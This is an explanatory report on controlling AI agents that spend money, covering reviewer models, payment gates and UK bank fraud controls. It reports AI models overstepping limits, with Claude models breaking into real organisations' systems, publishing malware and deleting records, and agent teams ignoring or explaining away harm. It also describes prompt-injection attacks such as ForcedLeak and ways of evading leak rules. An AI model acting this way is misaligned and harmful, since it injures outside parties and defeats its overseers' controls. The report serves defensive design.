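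## Can a second model serve as the independent approver?

A language model can review all 400 of an agent's daily tool calls as they arrive, and it checks the last one as carefully as the first. Trębacz and colleagues report that OpenAI's Codex stops to wait for a person about 200 times less often when a second model handles the approval requests. That reviewer denied 90.3% of simulated cases of overreach and 99.3% of simulated prompt injections. Anthropic found that its reviewer for Claude Code wrongly blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions, but let through 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had overreached.

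A reviewer that misses 17% of bad actions would still add a lot of protection if its mistakes were unrelated to the agent's. But if whatever misleads the agent also misleads the reviewer, the second approval adds little, even if the reviewer rarely makes mistakes overall.

### When both models miss the same fraud

Suppose an agent and an approver both face a series of fraudulent invoices. The agent misses a fraud with probability p1 and the approver with probability p2. The probability that both miss it is

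p1·p2 + r·√(p1(1 − p1)·p2(1 − p2))

where r is the correlation of their errors. If the errors are unrelated, r is 0 and only the first term remains. If the two models miss exactly the same frauds, r is 1.

If each model misses 5% of frauds and their errors are independent, both miss 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of frauds. If the correlation between their errors, r, is 0.5, both miss 0.0025 + 0.5 × 0.05 × 0.95, or about 2.6%, which is ten times as many. The approver then catches fewer than half of the frauds the agent missed, although it catches 95% of frauds overall.

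The value of r can be low even when the approver adds no protection. Suppose the agent misses one fraud in 1,000 and the approver misses 11%, including every fraud the agent misses. In that case, r would be only about 0.09. A company testing an approver should therefore directly measure the share of the agent's mistakes that the approver catches.

### How often language models share mistakes

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured r, the correlation between two models' errors, for nine models from seven developers. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and an answer counted as wrong if it differed from the majority view of 100 people. The correlation averaged 0.39 and ranged from 0.16 to 0.60. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such item.

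The table applies these correlations to the example in which each model misses 5% of frauds.

| Correlation of errors | Both miss | Approver catches, of the frauds the agent missed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 0.25% | 95% |
| 0.16 (Kohli's least similar pair) | 1.0% | 80% |
| 0.39 (Kohli's average) | 2.1% | 58% |
| 0.60 (Kohli's most similar pair) | 3.1% | 38% |
| 1 (identical errors) | 5.0% | 0% |

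These are only illustrations, because Kohli's models were wrong about a third of the time and were not approving actions.

Adding more models helped little. Kohli's nine models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones under a standard formula for correlated votes, and a majority vote did not outperform the best single model by a statistically significant margin.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. On a second set of questions, answered by 349 models, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. Pairs from the same developer agreed somewhat more, but so did pairs of more accurate models, even when different companies had made them. A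 company that picks the two best models available may therefore get less independence than it expects.

Some pairs of models are more independent than others. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) scored how much pairs drawn from 38 models shared errors on ten benchmarks, with 0 meaning no more than expected by chance. Pairs whose written answers were most similar in structure averaged 0.167, and the least similar pairs averaged 0.086.

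In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%. A payment gate could make some use of this by holding a payment whenever any of 15 approvers objects, but their false alarms would also add up.

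All these studies used questions with a known answer, and none measured shared errors in approving payments. Shared errors could be rarer or more common in approvals than in these studies. Many payments are easier to judge than a hard exam question, but an attacker chooses what the models read and can pick text that misleads both.

An approver's miss rate can also be far above 5%. *MemeEconomy* (2026) tested three models as real-time reviewers of agents that chose memes to post in a simulated online community. GPT-5.1 stopped a third of the most harmful choices, and Qwen3-235B and Gemini 3 Flash each stopped half. These figures appear to come from only about 19 decisions per model, so they are imprecise.

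### Anthropic's shop manager

Anthropic tried a model as an approver in a small shop at its San Francisco office. An agent called Claudius, a version of Claude, ran the shop. It chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers, who were Anthropic's staff. In the first phase it lost money, partly because staff talked it into selling them tungsten cubes at a loss. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes the second phase, which the company ran with the startup Andon Labs.

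Anthropic gave Claudius a newer model and better tools, including customer records, a web browser and a list of what each item had cost. It also added a manager, an agent called Seymour Cash, which set sales targets and told Claudius that every financial decision needed its approval. The manager was meant partly to stop Claudius from handing out discounts and free items.

Discounts fell by about 80% and the number of items given away halved. The manager denied more than 100 of Claudius's requests for lenient treatment of customers but approved about eight times as many. It also tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits. Anthropic notes that both give up all the revenue from a sale, whereas a discount may give up only part. Weeks with a loss became rare, but Anthropic thinks the shop may have started making money in spite of the manager.

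Users of Claude Code approve an even larger share of requests, but most of those requests are harmless. The manager, however, was judging requests for leniency, the weakness it was supposed to correct. Anthropic attributes the manager's failure partly to the fact that it ran on the same model as the shopkeeper and had many of the same blind spots. For example, both were ready to agree in advance on a price for a large quantity of onions. They dropped the plan only after an employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts.

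Anthropic found required procedures more useful than the manager. When a customer asked for a new product, Claudius had to look up prices and delivery times before making an offer. Its prices rose and its delivery estimates got longer, but both became more realistic. The procedure probably helped more because it brought in facts from outside the conversation, while the manager mostly added another opinion. But Anthropic changed several things at once, and its staff had begun to tire of pressing for deals, so it is unclear how much each change contributed.

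The two agents also ran a vending machine in the Wall Street Journal newsroom, where reporters tried to get things for free. The newspaper's *We Let AI Run Our Office Vending Machine* (2025) describes how a reporter presented forged records of a board meeting that suspended the manager's authority. Claudius told the manager that the records looked fraudulent, and the manager demanded confirmation. After further discussion, the manager accepted the forgery, and everything in the machine became free.

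Both models identified the fraud at first, so the failure was not simply a shared inability to detect it. Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested that Claudius had accumulated too much text to keep track of its instructions. Whatever the cause, the manager's decisions depended on what people could convince it was true. The documents would not have affected a policy gate with a fixed list of people allowed to change prices.

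### Diffusion of responsibility

People in a group often do less about a problem than they would alone, because each can leave it to somebody else. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern among AI agents.

In their main test, Srinivasan and colleagues had agents build software to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software had to catch at least 95% of cases while keeping the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less. The two goals could not both be met on the available data, so the test showed which one the agents would sacrifice. The researchers compared one agent with a team of nine, in which a project manager divided the work among eight programmers. All nine used the same model.

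A model's safety when working alone was a poor predictor of its safety in a team. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models tested, the share of sepsis cases caught by the team's software was 59 percentage points lower than the share caught by the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and 5 points or less for the other two models. In a second test, the agents built a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation, and Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points.

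Teams were less likely to test the finished software on real data, and so less likely to discover that it missed patients. When they did, they more often ignored the problem, explained it away or left it to another agent. Each programmer did act sensibly in staying within its assigned task.

Srinivasan and colleagues then tried several remedies. The one most like dual approval required a reviewer to accept each programmer's work before it counted as finished. They tested this with separate reviewers, with programmers reviewing one another, and with the project manager as reviewer. In some runs they also told reviewers to consider the safety of the whole system. None of these arrangements reliably closed the gap.

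Naming one programmer as safety lead worked much better. The lead was responsible for the safety of the finished system and could change any file. The table shows each arrangement's gain over the ordinary team in the share of sepsis cases caught, in percentage points across all five models. The last column shows how much of that gain remains after accounting for whether any agent tested the software, found the harm and tried to fix it.

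| Arrangement | Gain over the ordinary team | Gain not explained by testing, finding and fixing |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 | 3.9 |
| Group chat | 12.5 | 3.2 |
| Safety lead | 26.4 | 6.4 |
| Written safety specification | 15.2 | 14.4 |
| Safety lead and specification | 31.8 | 12.0 |

The gain from the group chat could be due to chance. The specification the project manager wrote before dividing the work seems to have made agents' individual decisions more cautious, but it did not make them test more.

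The study covers only Claude models, and these behaviours explained the gap much less clearly for the news recommender. It also involved no attacker, which matters because a lead who can change any file has the concentrated power that segregation of duties is meant to prevent. If hidden text deceived the lead, nobody else could stop the attack.

A company could make one approver responsible for checking the whole payment but give it no ability to pay. If one agent instead checks the amount, another the supplier and a third the delivery, each may rely on the others to check whether the invoice is genuine. Srinivasan and colleagues did not test this single-approver arrangement.

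### Making the approver more independent

The simplest step is to start the approver in a fresh conversation. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to rate the same actions both as something the model had just done and as something a user presented in a new conversation. The models often rated their own recent actions as safer. In one test, they were five times as likely to approve a piece of code that followed a malicious instruction when they had just written it as when a user presented it. Telling a model in a new conversation that it had written the code had little effect, so the problem came mostly from continuing the same conversation.

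Using a different developer's model may help further. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code and writing that Claude Opus 4.6 had produced. Two reviews by Opus in fresh sessions found 42.7% of the errors between them, while one review by Opus and one by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. However, this was not significantly more than two reviews by GPT-5.4 found, so GPT-5.4 may have been the better reviewer. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a smaller model from another company, did no better than Opus reviewing its own work, which suggests that independence is of little use if the second model cannot recognise the problem.

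An approver that never reads the untrusted text cannot be deceived by it directly. Anthropic hides the agent's comments and tool results, such as web pages and files, from its reviewer for Claude Code. When Anthropic added these back, the reviewer did worse on Anthropic's tests of overreach. When Anthropic removed the user's messages as well, the reviewer missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly requested.

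Withholding text also removes information the approver may need. An approver given only "pay the attached invoice" and the agent's tool call cannot check the account number unless ordinary software fetches the supplier file.

Anthropic has some evidence that this kind of information helps. Apollo Research, a company that tests AI safety, inserted simulated attacks into records of real coding work. Anthropic then improved its reviewer, mainly by giving it facts about the environment, such as whether a code repository was public, and reports that the share of attacks missed fell from 12% to 7%. The reviewer also got new rules about handling data, so the extra facts may not account for the whole improvement.

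Asking the approver a narrow question could help because the approver has no task of its own to finish. Trębacz and colleagues argue that an agent under pressure to complete its work may treat an approval as an obstacle, whereas the approver only has to decide whether one action should run. This is plausible, but they did not compare narrow questions with broad ones. A question like "Does this account match the supplier file?" is narrower still, and ordinary software could answer it without a model.

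Finally, the company can limit the approver's authority. Ali (2026), in *Who May Overrule the Agent?*, tested two small open models as reviewers of another agent's choice among seven options. With full authority to overrule the agent, each reviewer replaced 85 of the 96 correct choices with worse ones. Ali then allowed a replacement only if software could confirm that the original broke a stated requirement and that the replacement met it. Under this rule, neither reviewer replaced a correct choice with a worse one.

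The rule also stopped reviewers from improving choices that were acceptable but not the best. In a second set of tasks, where the agent had to choose a public project, the rule reduced the share of best choices in these cases by 51 percentage points with one model and 88 with the other. This restriction matters little for a payment approver, whose job is not to find a better payment.

Ali did not test an approver that can only deny. Such an approver could still wrongly block payments to suppliers, but it could not redirect money or start a payment by itself. The approver must also be out of the agent's reach. According to an industry analysis cited by Jing, agents can defeat separation of duties by sending their requests through one another.

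### An attack must deceive both models

A fallible approver can still help. Even with a correlation of 0.5, the second model in the earlier example nearly halves the share of frauds that get through, from 5% to 2.6%.

A test of coding agents found a larger reduction. Anthropic hired Trajectory Labs to run 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each. Anthropic reports that 19.03% of the attacks succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol when Codex ran without approvals, and 5.83% when a second model reviewed its requests. The second setting also keeps Codex's sandbox on, which may explain part of the reduction. OpenAI has since updated its reviewer. Anthropic also competes with OpenAI, so it has an interest in the results. Only 0.09% of the attacks succeeded against Claude models without a reviewer, which left little room to measure how much Anthropic's own reviewer adds.

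Roughly 31% as many attacks succeeded with the reviewer as without it. In OpenAI's own tests, the same product's reviewer missed only 0.7% of simulated injections. The two tests used different attacks, so the gap between these figures does not measure how correlated the agent's and reviewer's failures are. But it does show why a company should not estimate how often attacks will succeed by multiplying an agent's failure rate by a reviewer's published miss rate.

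A second model is most useful as an approver when the attacker's goal is unrelated to the user's request. If hidden text in an invoice leads the agent to try to email out the customer database, an approver that has read only "pay the attached invoice" can easily identify the email as unrelated. If the text leads the agent to try to pay the wrong account, the action is harder to catch because it looks much like what the user requested.

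Overreach poses a similar difficulty. Anthropic examined the dangerous actions its reviewer had missed and found that the reviewer had usually recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. In one example, a user asked the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change, and both the agent and the reviewer took this as permission to overwrite the project's history. A second model is least likely to help with this kind of error, so a company that raised its payment limits because a model now approves every payment could lose more than before.

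## Which harms do authorisation controls miss?

A policy gate can check whether an agent is permitted to make a payment, but not whether the payment is right. *AC4A* (2026), which presents an access-control system for agents, acknowledges that such a system can ensure only that an agent's action is permitted, not that it is correct. Some harms get through because a rule is missing, and a company can prevent these by adding the rule. In Muruaga's tests, for example, attackers deleted files that no rule protected. Other harms would remain however carefully the company wrote its rules, because someone with authority approves the harmful action or because there is no action that a gate can check.

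### A wrongdoer who controls the approvals

Suppose the owner of a small company tells his agent to invoice 300 other firms for work that nobody did. The gate holds the invoices for approval, and he approves them. *Agentic Commerce Bench* (2026), a test of fraud detection for agents that spend money, uses the standard term "first-party fraud" for losses that the authorised party causes. Identity checks don't help here, because the identity is genuine.

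Segregation of duties does not restrain an owner who appoints the approver and can rewrite the rules. Someone who runs an agent on their own laptop has no colleague to act as approver.

Refusal training works better than authorisation controls against harms the owner wants, because the developer, not the owner, chooses what the model declines. But the model behind Claude Fable 5.1 failed to refuse about one in ten malicious requests in Anthropic's coding test, and a determined user can switch to an open model and retrain it to stop refusing. Even so, if the owner wants to commit fraud, the model's refusal may be the only obstacle inside the company.

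### Harm that lies in words

An agent can do harm without making a tool call. A user might ask it for a letter that imitates a bank's fraud department, copy the text from the screen and send it himself. In the same way, he could get instructions for making a poison. Even Li and Zhao, who would replace refusal with controls on actions, accept that a model should learn to withhold text that is dangerous in itself.

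An article from the technology publisher O'Reilly argues for checking agents' actions outside the model, but it also explains that such checks cannot make some judgements. A gate can check the amount in a payment record, for example, but there is no such field for whether an email is fraudulent. The article would leave that judgement to the model and limit the consequences by making actions reversible and having a person review the larger ones. These measures help if the judgement leads to a payment that somebody can stop, but not if the harm comes from a recipe for poison that the user has already read.

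A company can also run a classifier over everything the model writes, but a classifier has to interpret language, so it can make the same kinds of mistakes as a model deciding whether to refuse.

Neither authorisation controls nor refusal addresses mistaken advice. If an agent wrongly tells a finance manager that a purchase is exempt from tax, she may act on the advice and incur a penalty. The request is harmless, so the model has no reason to refuse it, and the agent breaks no authorisation rule by answering. A more accurate model would help, as would having an accountant check the advice.

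### A real supplier and a false invoice

A list of approved accounts does not stop an approved supplier from charging for goods that never arrived. The payee is on the list, the amount is under the limit and the approver sees a familiar name.

*E-Commerce Bench* (2026) tests agents on this kind of deception by having them run a simulated business. Of the 576 suppliers they can deal with, 152 run scams. Some refuse to sell anything until the agent buys a $1,000 membership, then never provide the members' prices they promised. The benchmark scores an agent by the money it loses:

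share of spending lost = payments to fraudulent suppliers / all payments

*Agentic Commerce Bench* reports finding no earlier benchmark of agent security that measured whether somebody improperly obtained money, rather than whether somebody manipulated the agent. If an agent paid fraudulent suppliers £10,000 out of £200,000 without being hijacked, most security tests would record no failure, whereas a score based on the share of money lost to fraud would be 5%. The paper's list of frauds includes overcharging, billing twice and splitting payments to stay under a threshold, all of which criminals already use against card payments.

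The company can respond by comparing each invoice with its own records. Suppose it ordered ten tonnes of steel at 480 pounds a tonne, and the warehouse recorded the arrival of eight. The gate could then enforce

payment ≤ agreed price × quantity received

and pay no more than 3,840 pounds of a 4,800-pound invoice. Neither the supplier nor the agent may be able to edit the warehouse's record, or the check is worthless. *AgentCap* (2026), another system for controlling agents, guarantees that every action satisfies its policy, but acknowledges that this cannot make up for a source that the company wrongly trusts.

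The comparison is harder for services. If a consultant bills for 12 hours of advice, the company may have no independent record of the hours. Supporting documents are also becoming easier to fake. *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (2026) warns that image generators could supply realistic invoices and payment screenshots, although the fraud warnings it reviews do not link any documented case to a particular image model. A photograph of a signed delivery note is therefore weaker evidence than the warehouse's own count.

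Refusal training adds almost nothing when an agent receives a false invoice. Paying a supplier's invoice is a legitimate request, and a false one need not contain any hidden instruction for the model to resist. A capable model might detect that the price has doubled since last month, but that depends on its skill at checking facts, and a separate program or an employee could make the same comparison.

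### Data leaving through a permitted channel

The invoice agent also has to email suppliers. Suppose a hidden instruction directs it to include a competitor's prices in its next email to one of them. The gate allows the email because the address is on the approved list. Singh and Srinivasa point out that authorising a destination does not authorise what is sent there.

An approved destination can also come under somebody else's control. O'Reilly's article describes ForcedLeak, a flaw in Salesforce's agent platform, Agentforce, that researchers at the security company Noma disclosed in September 2025. An attacker could hide instructions in a web form for sales enquiries. When an employee asked the agent to process the enquiry, the agent sent customer data to an outside address. That address was on Salesforce's trusted list, but its registration had lapsed, and the researchers bought it for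 about five dollars.

A gate can inspect the contents of a message as well as its address. Singh and Srinivasa tried a rule that blocked any upload containing a complete line from a file of secrets. Every legitimate upload in the test still went through, but two attacks evaded the rule by sending a secret without the rest of its line. In another of their tests, the software they used to detect leaks missed three. They tested one small model on their own tasks, so their results can't be used to estimate how often this would happen in a company. But the tests do show that a rule can handle legitimate traffic correctly and still miss attacks.

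No check on individual actions can close this gap entirely. *Local Allow, Global Deny* (2026) gives the example of an assistant that reads a calendar, proposes times for a meeting and sends them. Each step is permitted, but the proposed times may reveal when the user is busy. Computer scientists call the strict rule against such leaks noninterference. Let O(s, p) be what outsiders see when the agent holds secret information s and public information p. Nothing about the secret leaks if

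O(s₁, p) = O(s₂, p) for any two secrets s₁ and s₂

Testing this rule requires comparing two runs that differ only in the secret, but a gate checks one run at a time. The rule is also too strict for useful work, because an assistant that obeyed it would have to propose times without considering the user's private appointments.

Some leakage is therefore unavoidable, and small leaks accumulate over repeated messages. If an agent can choose among k permitted messages, each message can convey up to log₂ k bits. A choice among 16 meeting times can convey four bits. An eight-digit account number takes about 27 bits, so seven such messages could reveal it.

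The most reliable remedy is to keep the secret from the agent, since an agent that cannot open the payroll file cannot leak it. This does not protect information the agent needs for its work. Refusal training helps there, because the best models ignore nearly all the hidden instructions in public tests, but it does not limit how much leaks when an instruction succeeds.

### Victims with no place in the approval chain

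A company designs its controls mainly to protect its own money and data. Suppose it uses an agent to chase unpaid bills, and an error in its records leads the agent to email threats to 500 customers who have already paid. A daily limit of 500 emails permits this, and an employee may even have approved the wording. The customers cannot object until afterwards, and the company may lose nothing.

Outsiders can set their own controls if they own the system that the agent uses. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (2026) proposes that the owner of the data should set the limit on what any agent may do with it. The agent's builder could tighten that limit but never loosen it. This would let a hospital protect its records from another organisation's agent. The patients described in the records would still depend on the hospital to choose good rules, and the arrangement would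 not help someone who only receives an email from the agent.

A developer can train a model to consider outsiders, for example by declining to write an abusive demand for money. In the billing example, however, the model has no information showing that the customers have paid, so it has no reason to refuse to write a polite but mistaken demand. Such a demand can still frighten people. If the law made the company pay for this harm, the company would have a reason to check its records before the agent writes to anyone.

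### When customers authorise the fraud themselves

British banks' authorisation controls miss a large class of losses. The banks distinguish unauthorised fraud, in which a criminal moves money without the account holder's permission, from authorised push payment (APP) fraud, in which a criminal tricks the account holder into sending it. Dynamic linking, which ties a customer's approval to one amount and one payee, offers little protection against APP fraud. The customer sees the true amount and payee and approves both because she believes, for example, the payee is her builder.

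Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026) reports figures for the first half of 2026 from UK Finance, the banks' trade association. Authorised push payment (APP) fraud cost £316 million across 138,345 cases, 22% more than the amount lost a year earlier. Losses to unauthorised fraud fell by 2% to £343.5 million, and financial firms blocked a further £810.5 million, about 70% of attempted unauthorised fraud by value.

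The invoice example is what the industry calls an invoice and mandate scam, in which a criminal persuades someone to redirect a genuine payment. According to UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026), these scams cost £41.3 million in 2025, the lowest total on record, of which businesses lost £28 million. UK Finance explains that businesses often make large genuine payments, which makes a false one harder to spot. Victims with business accounts got back 38% of their losses, compared with 71% for those with personal accounts.

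Since October 2024, UK banks have had to reimburse most individuals, very small businesses and small charities for authorised push payment (APP) fraud on domestic transfers. The maximum is £85,000 a claim, and the sending and receiving banks each pay half. Which?'s *How scam refund rules are reducing fraud* notes that a bank can reject a claim if the customer was complicit or particularly careless.

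The rule changed the receiving bank's incentives most. The victim is usually another bank's customer, so the receiving bank had less reason to care whether a criminal was using one of its accounts to collect stolen money. The rule made it pay half the loss, so each such account now cost it money. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), a study for the Payment Systems Regulator, found that banks responded by more closely monitoring incoming payments and the accounts receiving them.

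Some banks also moved from simple thresholds, which treat every payment of 5,000 pounds alike, towards checks based on the type of scam, the amount and the customer's risk. They held suspicious payments and had specialist staff talk to customers, who often needed persuading that they were being deceived. After introducing such measures, one firm reported losses of about half what it had forecast.

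Frontier Economics estimates that the value of APP scams fell by about 21% compared with 2023, or £73 million a year, while banks' other costs rose by between £44 million and £56 million. All banks came under the rule at once, so the study had no comparison group. The largest falls were at the firms with the highest earlier losses, which is consistent with the new incentive, but those firms also had the most room to improve.

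The estimated fall appears to contradict UK Finance's figures, which show APP losses rising by 19% in 2025. UK Finance (2026) explains that it counts a scam when the bank closes the claim, while Frontier Economics counts it when the payment is made. Victims of investment scams may take 18 months to report them, so recent claims include many older payments. UK Finance also counts international payments and larger businesses, which the reimbursement rule does not cover. The evaluation's data end in September 2025, so they do not cover the rise in 2026.

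The Payment Systems Regulator (2026) reports no sign, in the first 18 months, of the carelessness that some people had expected from customers who knew they would get their money back. Banks rejected only 3% of claims for lack of care.

Companies that use agents may respond to liability in the same way. If a company had to compensate outsiders its agent harmed, it would have a financial reason to extend its controls to protect them.

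### How banks judge a customer's purpose

Banks use authorisation controls, but the law also requires them to consider who their customers are and what they are doing with their money. Before opening a business account, a UK bank must identify the customer and establish what the account is for. It then watches for activity that does not fit, such as large cash deposits by a company that said it would trade online. Banks also screen customers and payments against official sanctions lists.

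A bank customer may have full authority over an account and still be unable to move the money. If a bank employee suspects that the money comes from crime, she must report it to a designated colleague, who decides whether to send a suspicious-activity report to the National Crime Agency. The bank can ask the agency for consent before going ahead with a transaction, and it generally must not tell the customer about the report.

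Branch staff judge purpose more directly. Under the Banking Protocol, they look for signs that somebody is pressuring or deceiving a customer, and they call the police if they find any. UK Finance describes a case from April 2025 in which two customers had paid roofers £16,000. They came back to the branch because the roofers wanted another £15,000. The roofers had followed them and were waiting outside in a van. Staff called the police, who arrested both roofers on suspicion of fraud. No payment limit or second signature would have revealed what was wrong. UK Finance says the scheme prevented £58.8 million in losses in 2025.

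These checks are the closest banking equivalent to refusal, because the bank can turn down a request from someone who is entitled to make it. They also protect people outside the bank, such as the victims of a customer's crimes. Sanctions screening is the least like refusal, because it matches names against a list, as a policy gate does. It can stop an innocent payment, or stop a fraudulent one by luck, as it did in the Bangladesh theft when the word "Jupiter" triggered a match.

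The comparison is also imperfect because banks separate the judgement from the person who handles the payment. A thief who deceives a clerk must still get past the monitoring software and the compliance department. When a model refuses, the judgement comes from the same system the thief is trying to deceive. A separate classifier or reviewing model is closer to the banks' arrangement.

Banks have better evidence than AI agents do. They verify identities, keep years of transaction records and can hold a payment while they ask questions. An agent often has only one conversation and a claim it cannot check. Giving it more information might improve its judgement, but the company deploying it would then have to protect that information from the agent's mistakes.

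Even with this evidence, banks sometimes fail badly. In 2021 a court fined NatWest £264.8 million for failing to properly monitor Fowler Oldfield, a Bradford jewellery business. The bank had expected the company to turn over about £15 million a year. Instead, the company deposited about £365 million over five years, most of it in cash, and brought some of it to branches in bin bags. Several employees reported their suspicions, but the bank did not act on them adequately.

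Banks can also be too cautious. They have closed the accounts of legitimate charities that work in countries under sanctions, much as an over-cautious model refuses a legitimate request. Purpose is difficult for both banks and models to judge. Banks assess it in addition to using limits and dual approval, which they apply whether or not a customer is honest.

### When the boundary is missing

A control gives no protection if the people relying on it wrongly believe it is working. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes four incidents in which this happened. An outside company had built hacking exercises in which a Claude model had to retrieve a secret from a fictional target. The instructions said the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open, and the models broke into real organisations' systems.

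Four models were involved, in seven runs. They ran without the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic applies to its released models, which is normal for such tests. The outer boundary was also absent, so the organisations they attacked had little protection beyond their own defences and the models' judgement.

The models' judgement failed in different ways:

- Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in the public repository that supplies most Python programs, and 15 systems installed it. The model kept stating that it was in a simulation despite strong evidence that it was not.
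- Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise covered it, because the fictional target had a similar name. It downloaded users' data and deleted records.
- An internal research model tested whether the internet was real and wrongly concluded that it was a copy. When it realised its mistake, it stopped.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it had been unable to abandon the task.

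When Anthropic first reported three of the incidents in July, it described them as closer to operational failures, because the models had written that they were in a simulation. It has since concluded that biased reasoning and recklessness in the models also contributed. Biased reasoning here means interpreting evidence in whatever way lets the model continue, and recklessness means being willing to cause harm to finish a task.

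Anthropic's experiments support this view. Anthropic reran Mythos 5 from points in the original record, making it clearer that the environment was real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often but behaved much the same, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The research model may have stopped by luck, because it continued the attack in most reruns. Opus 4.7 responded better, and went ahead much less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

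In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions about 80% of the time. The newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time, and only after correctly writing that the environment was simulated. Their rate might therefore be lower on a real network.

Refusal training was poorly suited to this situation because the models had a legitimate instruction to attack something, so they could not simply decline to hack. They had to recognise that their permission did not cover the systems they had reached. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells a model to carry out a cyberattack. It searched about 481 million records of other runs and found no further incidents as serious. Many of those runs would have given a model no opportunity to harm outsiders, so the search does not show how often models behave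 well without a boundary.

Controls outside the model would have prevented the harm. Anthropic believes working isolation would have prevented the incidents. Its hacking classifiers would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth, and Claude Code's automatic reviewer would have blocked two. A different monitor, which reads a model's reasoning after the event, missed the Mythos 5 incident because it relied on that reasoning and wrongly concluded that the environment was simulated. Approvers who rely on an agent's summary can repeat the agent's mistakes in the same way.

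A company can reduce this risk by testing its boundaries. Before an isolated run starts, ordinary software could try to reach an outside address and cancel the run if the connection succeeds. This check does not help when internet access is intentional. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate test in which the UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took unauthorised actions there too.

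### Coverage of each harm

In the table, "fully" means the approach stops the harm whatever the model writes, as long as the rules are correct and nothing can bypass them. Refusal training never qualifies, because a trained model can still fail.

| Harm | Authorisation controls | Refusal training |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden text directs a payment to an unlisted account | Fully | Partly |
| An agent tries to exceed a payment limit to finish its task | Fully | Partly, if training also covers staying within its authority |
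| An employee uses the agent to steal from the company | Partly, if somebody else must approve | Partly |
| An owner who controls the approvals uses the agent for fraud | Not at all | Partly |
| The agent writes dangerous instructions or a fraudulent letter for its user | Not at all | Partly |
| The agent gives bad advice in good faith | Not at all | Not at all |
| An approved supplier sends a false invoice | Partly, if independent records exist | Not at all |
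| Hidden text makes the agent leak data through a channel it needs | Partly | Partly |
| A permitted action harms an outsider | Partly, if the outsider or the law imposes a control | Partly, if the model can recognise the harm |
| The boundary is missing and nobody has noticed | Not at all, unless another control remains | Partly, if the model recognises that it has no permission |
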